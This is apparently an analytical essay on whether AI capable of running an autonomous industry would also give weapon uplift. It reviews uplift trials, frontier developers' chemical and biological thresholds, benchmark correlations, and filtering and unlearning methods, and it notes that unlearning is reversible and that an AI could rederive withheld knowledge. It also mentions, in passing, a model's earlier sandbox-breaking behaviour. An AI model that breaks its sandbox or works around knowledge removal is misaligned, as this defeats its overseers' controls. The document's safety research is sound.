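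An even larger gap for the question of autonomous industry is that people did all the physical work in the trial, whereas an AI running a factory would have its own machines. Chan and colleagues describe a system in which AI directs a two-armed robot that grows cells about as well as people do by hand. This is only one routine procedure, but it was one of the three central tasks in the trial, and a robot doesn't need to learn it from YouTube videos.

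Larger trials would help, but they couldn't measure weapon uplift directly, even if anyone were allowed to run such a trial. In the amateur example, AI raised the chance of success from 1 in 5,000 to 4 in 5,000. A trial would need more than 20,000 people in each group to detect that increase reliably by the usual statistical standards. Researchers therefore test single stages or harmless stand-ins and estimate the rest.

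Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) go further in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. After trying out their own protocol on volunteers, they concluded that researchers should stop looking for statistical significance and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. This is good advice for learning why AI helps or fails, as the finding about YouTube shows. But researchers still need to count successes, because a description can't show whether someone's chance of success has risen from 5% to 10%.

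### Tests on a screen and on paper

AI makes a much bigger difference when the work stays on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, some with a limit of up to 13 hours. People with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as people with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The need for physical work in Hong and colleagues' trial probably explains more of the difference between the two results than newer AI does, since both studies used models of about the same generation.

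Novices with AI also beat experts without AI on three of the four sets of problems for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, which makes the result less impressive. The models often did better alone than novices did with their help, perhaps because people asked poor questions or failed to use good answers. Studies of human users may therefore understate what an AI could do when it acts on its own, as an industrial AI would.

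Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and Nemesys Insights, ran a much larger study of planning. They recruited 527 people with limited technical training to write attack plans for fictional scenarios, some with an unnamed pre-release model and some with only a search engine. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had been written with the model. The researchers called an improvement material only if it was statistically significant, amounted to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appeared both when people wrote a plan from scratch with the model and when they used the model to revise an earlier plan.

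Only the plans for radiological weapons, which spread radiation or contamination, met that standard. These weapons are about the least likely of the four types to end a civilization. Biology, the field that worries many researchers most, showed the least uplift. Yet experts rated the model's teaching as expert-level in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the type of weapon, which was above the researchers' threshold for all four. An AI can evidently teach like an expert without improving people's plans much more than a search engine would.

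Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the scores are experts' guesses about what would have happened. The findings also describe the model without the safeguards Amazon added before release. In a repeat of the tests with those safeguards, the model no longer crossed the researchers' thresholds.

One published objection to laboratory trials like Hong and colleagues' is that they make AI look less dangerous than it is. Chan and colleagues cite an analysis arguing that researchers exaggerate the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing, and that current models can guide a user accurately through comparable work. Hong and colleagues' results give some support to the claim about tacit knowledge. They expected beginners to find growing cells hard because it depends on tacit knowledge, but more than half of the people without AI managed it. However, accurate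 guidance does not guarantee successful work, and hardly anyone in the trial completed all three central tasks.

Bengio and colleagues call the evidence of real-world uplift mixed in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. In one study they describe, models without safeguards helped substantially with stand-in tasks for acquiring a biological weapon. Earlier studies had found little or no effect, but they were small, had possibly unrepresentative participants and used models that were soon out of date. Bengio and colleagues think the newer studies and tests suggest that AI can help substantially more than the internet alone, but they want larger studies to confirm it. When the report appeared in February 2026, they were still waiting for a trial that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had helped to fund. This was probably Hong and colleagues'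 trial, which the Forum also helped to fund and which was published the same month. Its main result did not provide the confirmation.

Bengio and colleagues also point out that researchers know less about chemical risks than biological ones, and that most tests examine one AI tool at a time, whereas a real project might use several. They report continuing disagreement about whether AI mainly helps experts or makes novices dangerous. Public trials can't settle this because so few test experts. Treaties and security laws also restrict what researchers may test or publish.

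### The levels that developers watch for

AI companies have to decide whether a model is safe to release before anyone has settled these arguments. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two relevant levels for chemical and biological weapons, which are roughly as follows.

| Level | Who would get the help | What the model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Help them make a known weapon |
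| OpenAI's High | Novices with some relevant training | Help them make a known weapon |
| Anthropic's CB-2 | A well-resourced team without the rare expertise it needs | Replace that expertise in developing a new weapon |
| OpenAI's Critical | Experts, or nobody at all | Help experts develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or carry out the whole process through connected equipment |

The lower levels cover models that let more people do what some can already do. In OpenAI's general description, quoted by Bengio and colleagues, a model at the High level could "amplify existing pathways to severe harm". The higher levels cover new weapons and are closer to the concern about civilization's survival, but neither requires a weapon that could end civilization. The second way to reach Critical is especially relevant because an AI that can complete the process without people already has some of the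 abilities that autonomous industry needs.

OpenAI first treated models as High in this area in 2025, when it released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5-Thinking. It called this a precaution because it had no definitive evidence that they had reached that level. Anthropic has since become less tentative. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of its definitions and findings, lists Claude Mythos Preview as probably having crossed CB-1. In June 2026 Anthropic treated the more capable Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced actors.

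Anthropic then updated CB-2, its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons, in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The threshold previously covered an AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make these weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. It now covers one that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. An AI could greatly improve a weapons team's chances without being able to replace its rarest expert, so a model that falls short of CB-2 may still give substantial uplift. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such uplift.

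In September the company reached the same decision about Mythos 5.1, judging that it had CB-1 abilities but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) says this judgement holds "with some uncertainty". Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* says the company also treated a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, as having CB-1 abilities.

In November 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 to vetted users and released a public version, Fable 5.2, with filters that block most biology research, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In its newest decision on CB-2, the company again decided that the model had not reached it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes some of the evidence, which came from trials where people who already had expertise worked for up to 16 hours on one of two problems, one involving viruses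 that infect bacteria and the other rare earths.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days. The estimate for reports written with an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without the newer model. But no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. The model was good at searching the literature and analysing data, but bad at judging which ideas were new and which technical details mattered.

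These trials suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time, although the figures are opinions and estimates. Saving time is different from raising the chance of success. A state programme with years available would gain little from finishing a report two weeks sooner if the plan in it still wouldn't work. Speed would matter more in a race between weapons and self-sufficient machines, but only if the model sped up the work that had been holding the programme back.

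Mowshowitz agrees with Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.2 but complains that nobody outside the company can tell what result would have changed it. MCNAIR, which independently reviewed the public evidence about Mythos 5.1, raised a related concern about how heavily Anthropic depends on trials with people. As far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from May, two major models earlier. Publishing the pass mark before the test would address Mowshowitz's complaint. Gupta and colleagues show that researchers can do this for novices, but setting a pass mark for a team of experts working on something new would be much harder.

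## The argument that one set of abilities serves both

Researchers can test whether a chatbot helps people with laboratory work or attack plans, but they can't test an AI that runs an industry, because nobody has built one. The case for the bundling claim therefore starts from what such an AI would need to be good at. It has four premises:

1. Running an autonomous industry takes a broad range of science and engineering.
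2. Designing a civilization-ending weapon takes no ability outside that range, and no higher level of any ability within it.
3. An AI that has these abilities can apply them to a new goal.
4. Many actors can direct the AI.

If all four premises are true, an AI able to run an industry could design a civilization-ending weapon for many actors, though they would still have to build it. The first three premises are about what the AI can do, and the second is by far the easiest of these to doubt. The fourth is about who has access to the AI, which its owners can change.

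### How much science an industry needs

Cotra says AIs would need "a very broad array of very extreme capabilities" to survive and grow without people. The list of jobs, which runs from repairing power plants to etching chips, seems to support this, but it doesn't show that any one AI must know much science. Binder assumes that the machines use 2017 production methods and do no research, and still finds that their economy could copy itself. Someone can follow a recipe for making aluminium without understanding why it works. Perhaps an industry could consist of thousands of competent operators who each have a manual and know very little science.

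Factories employ engineers as well as operators because a recipe doesn't cover everything that can happen, and an industry without people would have to replace both. Binder also leaves out research, but the AI he describes still needs broad understanding. He assumes it can do every job a person can do remotely, and he argues that it could operate robots too, because remote work such as mechanical engineering and animation already requires spatial reasoning, real-time control and predicting how objects will move. Remote jobs also include a good deal of chemistry and biology. An industry staffed this way would have an AI with very broad abilities running factories that use fairly old technology.

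That is a prediction about how companies will reach autonomous industry, though, and another civilization might reach it differently. Autonomous industry itself requires only broad engineering ability and enough science to find out why things go wrong. It doesn't require sciences that the factories don't use, which is a problem for the second premise.

### Cotra's inference from supremacy

In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gives the boldest argument for the second premise. Supremacy in AI production is the stage when removing the humans would raise output, and she thinks it "entails supremacy on practically any objectively-measurable physical contest". A contest counts as objectively measurable if you could explain the goal to an alien and the alien could judge whether it had been met. Her examples include sending something to space, mining ore, terraforming a planet and "blowing something up".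 She thinks humans would be worse than useless at all of these, because making AI systems from the ground up already takes a diverse set of physical and scientific skills.

This is more plausible than it may sound, because supremacy is a demanding standard. If human chemists could still find better ways to purify silicon, removing them would eventually lower output, so the machines would not yet have reached supremacy. The standard therefore covers research as well as production, at least in every field that could improve production. An AI that outdid all human researchers in physics, chemistry, materials and engineering would very probably outdo them at designing weapons that draw on those fields.

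"Entails" is still slightly too strong. Making chips doesn't require growing viruses, so an AI could in principle surpass people at everything to do with chips and know less virology than they do. Supremacy is also a comparison with people, so it shows only that an AI could achieve what people already have. People have built large nuclear arsenals, so an AI that was better than people at every physical task could build one too. But nobody has made a disease able to end civilization, and if that is impossible, being better than people at making diseases would not enable an AI to do it.

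The larger difficulty is that a link between industry and weapons that appears only at supremacy would come too late. For weapons to act as a Great Filter, they have to arrive while the machines still need people, but Cotra places supremacy "well past the point of barely self-sufficient AI" and expects every country to depend completely on an automated military by then. The bundling claim therefore has to hold for much less capable machines.

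The inference from industrial ability to weapon uplift mostly fails at adequacy, the stage where machines can produce something unaided. Adequate machines may be worse than human engineers at every job, since Cotra requires only that they keep going, however poorly. They can make up for low quality with numbers. She imagines tens of thousands of today's AI agents writing huge amounts of bad code and, over years, advancing AI research a little. A weapons programme with good engineers would gain little from industrial machines of that standard. An amateur might gain more, because a mediocre engineer is better than none, but it's hard to see mediocre engineering producing a weapon that could end civilization. Even at parity, when losing the machines would hurt more than losing the people, Cotra expects humans to remain better at many important parts of the work, and weapon design could depend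 on those parts.

Cotra's forecast provides a good reply to this. She thinks AI will overtake people at AI research before it can run the factories. She expects AI to reach adequacy in research within the next couple of years, parity a couple of years after that, and supremacy within one more. The resulting AIs could learn new skills, including robotics, mining and semiconductor manufacturing, from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. Automating AI production would then mainly require installing the AI in enough places and building enough robots.

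If Cotra is right, the first industry to run without people will run poorly because it has too few robots, and the AI running it will already be a superb researcher. That AI could have been helping with weapons for some time before the factories could run alone. This is probably the best argument for the bundling claim, but it applies only if AI becomes a superb researcher first. In his debate with Cotra, Lee thought self-sufficient AI might never arrive. And a civilization that automated its mines and factories one job at a time, over centuries, might reach adequacy without ever building an AI that is a superb researcher.

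### An example with invented scores

Even a highly capable industrial AI helps with a particular weapon only if it has the skills that weapon requires. Suppose we score four skills from 0 to 10 and list the minimum level needed of each. The numbers are invented, and the two weapons represent broad classes.

| | Process engineering | Precision manufacture | Fault diagnosis | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
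| Running an industry | 6 | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Weapon A | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Weapon B | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 |

Call the level of skill *i* that industry needs a<sub>i</sub>, and the level that a weapon needs w<sub>i</sub>. Every AI able to run the industry is certain to have the skills for the weapon only if

w<sub>i</sub> ≤ a<sub>i</sub> for every skill *i*.

Weapon A passes. Weapon B fails because it needs 7 in biology and the industry needs only 1. It fails even though its scores add up to only 14, compared with 15 for weapon A and 21 for the industry. Running an entire economy may well be harder than designing a weapon, as people sometimes argue, but that doesn't show that an AI able to do the first has every ability needed for the second.

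The example assumes that strength in one skill can't make up for weakness in another, and that the AI gets no help from the actor using it. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares the actor's progress to climbing a ladder. Some rungs are already there, AI adds others, and any missing rung keeps the actor from reaching the top. A team of expert biologists could supply the skill that the industrial AI lacks for weapon B. However, that weapon requires only low levels of the other skills, so the AI would be giving the team the kind of help that is easiest to find elsewhere.

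Now suppose the AI can learn. If it gains one point a month in any skill it studies, it goes from 1 to 7 in biology in six months, and at one point a year it takes six years. Either way, it could eventually help with weapon B, and its current scores affect only how soon.

The time also depends on how it has to learn. Suppose it gains one point a month by reading, going from 1 to 4, but each of the last three points requires six months of laboratory practice. It would then need 3 + 18 = 21 months, and without a laboratory it would never get past 4. Something similar seems to happen with human novices, who gained far more from AI in Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tests than in Hong and colleagues' laboratory.

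Fast learning supports the second premise only if running an industry requires it. An industrial AI would have to learn, because machines break in new ways. But a system that already understands pumps can learn how a new pump fails without being able to master an unfamiliar science. That kind of learning might be enough unless the industry had to discover new science. An AI able to make such discoveries could probably teach itself biology as well.

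### Which weapons the claim fits

The bundling claim may therefore be true of some classes of weapon and false of others. It fits best where a weapon depends mostly on industrial capacity, as a large nuclear arsenal does. War planners have long understood this connection. They funded the input-output tables of the economist Wassily Leontief, whose work Binder's tables derive from, to find out how quickly industry could switch to making arms. Binder expects an automated economy to outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon. If output doubled every year, a country with a two-year head start would produce four times as much as its rival.

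Biology is the most likely gap between the abilities needed for autonomous industry and those needed for weapons. Binder points out that the machine economy consists of machinery, materials, energy and factories, so how fast it could grow doesn't depend on whether AI can replace doctors. The gap might close if AIs replaced robots with the small, lifelike self-copying machines that Cotra has in mind. Such an industry would need a lot of ability in something very close to biology. In the example, its biology score might rise from 1 to 8, which would be high enough for weapon B.

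The four-premise argument also requires its second and fourth premises to be true of the same class of weapon. An arsenal needs an industry, which few actors will own, even if many can talk to the AI. A biological weapon needs much less equipment, so more people could attempt one, but it depends on the skill that an industrial AI is most likely to lack. If the second premise held only for arsenals and the fourth only for biological weapons, the conclusion wouldn't follow.

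### Giving the machines a new goal

The third premise needs defending because a system that is good at something isn't always good at it for every purpose. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players at the board game Go, was superhuman at that one task. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, says that asking AlphaGo to do anything else was nonsense. Similarly, a controller trained only to keep a smelter at the right temperature could be superb at process engineering but unable to take requests.

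An industry made entirely of such controllers would be fragile. If copper ran short, something would have to redesign the motors to use aluminium, and if a factory burned down, another would have to start making its products. At least part of the system must therefore be able to accept a description of an object it has never made and work out how to make it. That part could also accept a description of a weapon component, and Binder remarks that nothing in the machines themselves needs to be designed for artillery shells rather than dinner plates.

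This answers the objection convincingly for manufacturing, but less so for design. A machine shop may be able to make anything it has a drawing for without being able to design it. An industry that only follows established methods might need very little original design, although one that had to cope with shortages for decades would need more.

An AI might also be able to help with a weapon but refuse to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' hazardous biological knowledge with how reliably they refused harmful requests. It found that the two may be independent, so a refusal is weak evidence about whether a model has the ability. The third premise requires only that the AI have the ability. Whether developers can remove it is a separate question.

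### Whether abilities rise together

In the invented example, an AI scores 7 in precision manufacture and 1 in biology. If real AI systems never had such uneven scores, the second premise could be true in practice even though industry doesn't need biology. Researchers have a lot of evidence about how uneven real scores are, because they give many of the same tests to the same models.

Researchers look for a general ability in AI models with a method borrowed from psychology. In 1904, Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and he proposed that a single general intelligence explained the pattern. For AI, researchers make a table of scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. They then find the weighted sum of the scores that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. If that sum accounts for most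 of the variation, they can use it to roughly predict a model's score on each test.

Studies differ on how many such factors there are. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) found three, and *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) found that a few "principal capabilities" could describe 77 models. Others have found one large factor. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), one factor accounted for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten tests. The *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement partly to test collections that cover too few of the abilities that matter.

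*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports the highest figure. Among 19 models with scores on five tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, compared with 40% to 60% in people. Some of this reflects progress over time, since newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the time trend from each test, the figure fell to 77%.

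Krakauer thinks the general factor has weakened as developers have trained models to specialize. On four of the tests, it accounted for 92% of the variation among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 onwards. The later group contained just four models, so the drop could easily be chance. He also found that after subtracting the general factor, the remaining correlations were mostly negative, with an average of −0.24. That average is weak evidence of specialization, because if five tests contribute about equally to the factor, subtracting it will push the average to about −0.25 by arithmetic alone. Stronger evidence is that hard mathematics still correlated positively with hard science, and simple arithmetic with coding.

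Epoch AI goes furthest in treating ability as one thing. The Epoch AI Capabilities Index combines 41 tests into a single number for each model, by a method that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes. Each model *m* has a capability C<sub>m</sub>, and each test *b* has a difficulty D<sub>b</sub> and a slope α<sub>b</sub>, which is how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. The expected score is

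σ(α<sub>b</sub>(C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about half marks. The index can't prove that ability has only one dimension, because the formula assumes it. The evidence is that the formula fits the scores well. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of tests, and tests from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, agreed nearly as well as tests from the same one.

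When Epoch AI looked for dimensions without assuming there was only one, the largest accounted for about half the variation. The second was barely distinguishable from noise. Epoch AI called it "Claudiness" because it separated out Anthropic's Claude models, which were relatively good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics.

One of the tests associated with Claudiness was the Factorio Learning Environment, where models build factories in a video game, which is about as close as these tests come to running an industry. *Frontier Lag* (2026), which examines how Epoch AI built the index, lists five categories: coding, mathematics, agentic tasks, knowledge and writing. None involves repairing a turbine or finding out why a chip factory has started making bad chips. The correlations therefore provide a good deal of evidence about work on a computer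 but almost none about physical industry.

### Tests of hazardous knowledge

The most direct evidence about weapons comes from *Safetywashing*, in which Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) checked whether supposed tests of AI safety really measured a model's overall capability instead. They combined twelve ordinary tests into a capability score for each model, then compared that score with the model's result on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could be useful for attacks.

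The correlations were −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for cybersecurity. They are negative because Ren and colleagues gave lower marks for more hazardous knowledge. More capable models nearly always had more of this knowledge. The average correlation between pairs of ordinary capability tests was 67.5%, but this comparison slightly overstates the strength of the link, because a score combined from twelve tests is less noisy than a score from any one of them and so tends to correlate more strongly with other measures.

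These models are old now. Mixtral 8x22B and Llama 3 70B were among the strongest in the group, and the weakest were tiny. Models that differ this much in ability will tend to rank in the same order on almost any knowledge test. WMDP also measures only whether a model picks the right answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry part of the test, warns that a higher score does not by itself show an operational ability to help with chemical weapons.

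Newer work suggests that AI's abilities in biology have kept pace with its other abilities. SecureBio, which tests AI for biological risks, has a public dashboard covering more than three years of models from nine companies. The best models have overtaken SecureBio's human experts, and scores are still rising. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), found that many biology tests no longer distinguish between models. Recent gains have been concentrated in the harder tasks, which researchers think matter more for real-world risk.

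SecureBio's dashboard includes a biology index built by the same method as Epoch AI's general one. Comparing the two indexes model by model would be a good way to update Ren and colleagues' result, especially for models released within a few months of each other.

Models built for something other than biology could also provide evidence. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) covers a coding model that performed at or below the level of three comparable open models on chemical and biological tests. This might be a small effect of specialization, but one of the three was also a coding model. The report's model is also far less specialized than AlphaGo was.

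### Correlation and necessity

AI abilities could rise together because they share a cause, even if none of them depends on another. Across cars on sale, engine power and stereo quality probably rise together because expensive cars have more of both, but a fast car doesn't need a good stereo. Developers train their AI models on much the same internet text, and bigger models with more computing power do better at most things. Ren and colleagues found that hazardous biological knowledge was correlated even more strongly with training compute (−91.1%) than with general capability. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) allows for this by making each ability in its statistical model depend partly on the AI model's size.

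Epoch AI describes two worlds that would produce nearly the same test scores. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything, so developers can only improve a model by increasing that ability. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and developers have to work on each one, which they do because customers want models that can do everything. Epoch AI takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic concentrated on coding and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. The large sums that developers spend on specialized training data may be stronger evidence, although that training could also build general skills that help with other tasks.

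The bundling claim would be much more likely to hold in the deep world, because any AI good enough to run an industry would be good at biology whether its makers wanted that or not. In the contingent world, a company that sold only factory controllers would have little reason to pay for training in biology. Its AI could look like the one in the invented example, and the correlation among today's models would reflect only what today's customers wanted to buy.

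Correlation is also the wrong measure. If the bundling claim is true, no AI that anyone could feasibly build can run an industry without also being able to help with weapons. One exception would refute the claim, and a correlation of 0.9 between the two abilities across all feasible AI systems is compatible with a few. The claim could also be true with a correlation of only 0.5, if many systems know about weapons but can't run an industry.

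No AI can run an industry yet, so the evidence comes from less capable models, nearly all of which developers built in similar ways for similar customers. This evidence gives some reason to expect that the first industrial AI will know a lot about weapons if developers carry on like this. To learn whether it has to, someone would need to try building a capable AI without that knowledge.

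## Whether industrial ability can be separated from weapon knowledge

Researchers have trained small models that lack particular kinds of hazardous knowledge. A developer who wanted an industrial AI without weapon knowledge could keep the relevant text out of its training data, remove the knowledge after training, or use many specialised systems instead of a general one. If any of these methods worked, it would be false that every feasible AI capable of autonomous industry also provides weapon uplift.

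The claim about AI as now built would still hold despite a single exception, unless developers widely adopted the method of filtering training text. At least one developer has begun to do so. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI said it had filtered the training text of its open-weight model, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge".

### Leaving the text out

A language model gets most of its knowledge from predicting the next word in an enormous collection of text, so it should know little about a subject that the collection barely covers. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training models from scratch without documents about hazardous biology. They listed terms typical of such documents and flagged any text that contained at least two of them. Their strict filter removed everything flagged, about 8% to 9% of the documents. A gentler filter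 used a small AI classifier to restore harmless documents during the last stage of training. Filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as training.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge. A model can score 46% on it by always choosing the longest answer, so they dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In another version, each model judged every answer without seeing the alternatives, and the filtered models did no better than guessing. They kept their common sense, reading comprehension and general knowledge, though a summary of the work, EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, mentions a slight loss of general knowledge with the strict filter.

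However, these models were small and weak, and none of the tests resembled running a factory. A filter that leaves reading comprehension intact might still damage skills that only more capable models develop.

Anthropic's filter covered chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological ones. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to score each document for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Because guessing would get 25%, the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing:

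(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 / 8.7 ≈ 0.33

Performance on prose, code, mathematics, general knowledge and ordinary science did not fall significantly. But two thirds of the advantage remained, and WMDP has no nuclear section, so the result doesn't show whether the nuclear part of the filter worked. Chen and colleagues found that filtering more aggressively mainly damaged ordinary biology, which an industry could do without, and ordinary chemistry, which it would need.

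Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested a finer filter that removes individual words and parts of words from training data. Models can learn from short pieces of text. For example, GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, picked up basic French from phrases inside English documents. Rathi and Radford's models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they removed medical content as a stand-in. Their largest filtered models scored around chance on medical exam questions. Filtering made the models slightly worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine, but no worse at other sciences or the humanities.

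With the best version of this filter, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were removed instead, the figure was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size, which is encouraging for filtering a very large industrial AI. However, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cautions that larger models learn more from each example, so even a small amount of hazardous text that the filter misses could teach them something dangerous.

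### Taking it out afterwards

Developers can also train a model on everything and remove the dangerous knowledge later. In circuit breaking, one of the methods O'Brien and colleagues tested, developers train the finished model further on both harmless and hazardous text. This training keeps the model's internal activity the same on harmless text but pushes it far from its old pattern on hazardous text, so that the model can no longer use what it knows about hazardous subjects. This kind of removal has often proved reversible, which suggests that it mostly suppresses knowledge without erasing it.

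Removing weapon knowledge may work better if it is planned before training begins. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) added a small group of extra artificial neurons, called a module, for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and specialised code. When the model was trained on virology text, it could use all its existing knowledge, but most of the learning took place in the virology module. Deleting that module then removed the model's knowledge of virology nearly as effectively as never training on it, while general performance stayed close to that of a model trained on everything. Each module can be kept or deleted, so one training run produces 2⁴ = 16 different models.

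The nuclear module is especially relevant to the bundling claim because the other experiments did not measure nuclear knowledge separately. But Roland and colleagues measured only how well their models predicted text, and the largest had 5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. They also warn that, although removing a subject hurt larger models' performance on it more, those models still did better on it than smaller ones. A huge model with no virology module could know less virology than an equally large model trained on unfiltered data, but still know more than a small model trained on virology.

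Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used this method in any of its production models. It also says some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

### Many narrow systems

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler argued that AI could do everything people want as a collection of services, each with a limited job, without anyone building a general agent. He was mainly concerned with the dangers of such an agent, but the same idea suggests an industry whose smelter controllers, inspection systems and repair robots are built with only the knowledge their own work requires and none about weapons.

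The difficulty is the faults that nobody designed a system to fix. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an economy has a million breakdowns a day and its narrow systems recognise 99.9% of them. That leaves 1,000 unrecognised breakdowns a day, or 30,000 after a month. The machines could scrap many of the broken parts and make new ones without finding out what went wrong. That might be wasteful, but an industry able to copy itself could keep running despite a lot of waste.

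Scrapping doesn't help when the same cause breaks the replacements too. Suppose a trace contaminant in the water starts ruining every batch of chips. The water system's readings are within specification, and the defect is new to the chip controllers. Finding the cause requires understanding both systems well enough to suspect a connection, which a thousand experts that each cover only one machine may never do. General AI hasn't mastered this kind of work either. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that leading systems still struggled to recover from basic errors in long workflows.

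Drexler's collection includes services that develop new services, and one of these could build a system to investigate the contaminated water. But if it can build a competent system for any job, it could also build one for designing weapons. Its makers could restrict which jobs it accepts, or train it without biology, but they would then be relying on refusals and filtering again.

Living things suggest that self-maintenance doesn't strictly require general intelligence. A forest replaces its dead trees and survives many kinds of damage without understanding any of them. Evolution took an extremely long time to produce forests, and they don't make computer chips. Still, a patient civilization might develop a self-repairing industry of narrow machines by trial and error. That possibility is a reason to doubt that industrial ability comes with weapon knowledge in every feasible AI. It is a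 much weaker reason to expect such an industry on Earth, where developers are already building general systems.

### Working out what was withheld

All three methods face the objection that an AI able to discover new science could work out whatever its makers had withheld. A reader raised it on LessWrong under a post by Roland and colleagues, asking whether removable modules would still be useful once models could rederive missing knowledge and keep learning. The reply was that they would, because relearning virology takes computing power, and a developer who controls the model can watch what it reads and step in before it gives dangerous instructions. This is a good defence of the modules as a precaution, but it implies that they would only slow a capable AI down. Kyle O'Brien, *Deep Ignorance*'s lead author, has also written that aggressive filtering may work for a time but won't keep working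 as models improve.

How serious the objection is depends on whether a model that lacks the facts can still learn them. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers. Without the summaries, the filtered models did little better than guessing. When given the relevant summary, they did almost as well as the unfiltered model, so the filter had removed the facts but not the ability to use them. The test doesn't show that these models could have done the research, because finding an answer in a paragraph is far easier than discovering it.

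An industrial AI has to be good at learning, but its developers might be able to make it bad at learning one subject. In O'Brien and colleagues' test, circuit breaking made models fail even when the answer was in the summary. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) combined filtering with repeated training steps that made a one-billion-parameter model worse at predicting medical text. The model then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as it would have needed after filtering alone. The method slows learning from text, but nobody knows whether it would slow an AI that could plan its own experiments.

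An AI might also fill the gap by generalising from subjects it was allowed to study. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict how proteins behave. They then compared how much the filtered and unfiltered models improved with size at predicting the effects of mutations. On non-viral proteins, the filtered models improved 99% as much as the unfiltered ones. On viral proteins, they improved only 36% as much, with a 95% confidence interval from 13% to 60%. Some ability carried over from the rest of biology, but most of it seems to have depended on the missing data. (As with removal after training, the protection was reversible.)

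These models can't reason about a problem or take measurements, so they are a poor guide to what a superb AI researcher could do. But they illustrate why biology may be hard to rediscover by thought alone. A protein's function depends on accidents of evolution, so someone usually has to observe it. Physics is easier to rediscover this way, because a researcher who knows the general laws can calculate many of the details.

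An AI that runs mines and chip factories would have furnaces, chemical plants and excellent measuring instruments, but no particular use for a virology laboratory. It would probably have to build one to rediscover the biology that was withheld from it, and its owners might notice. This protection fails if the owners want the weapon, or if somebody else who wants it already has a laboratory and can supply the measurements.

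### What an industry could do without

An industry based on metal and silicon needs little biology beyond how to control algae in its cooling water. Rathi and Radford's results suggest that when a biological subject is removed from a model's training data, most of the unintended loss is in closely related subjects, which this industry could also do without. If that remains true of much larger models, a developer could build an industrial AI that starts out with almost no knowledge of biological weapons.

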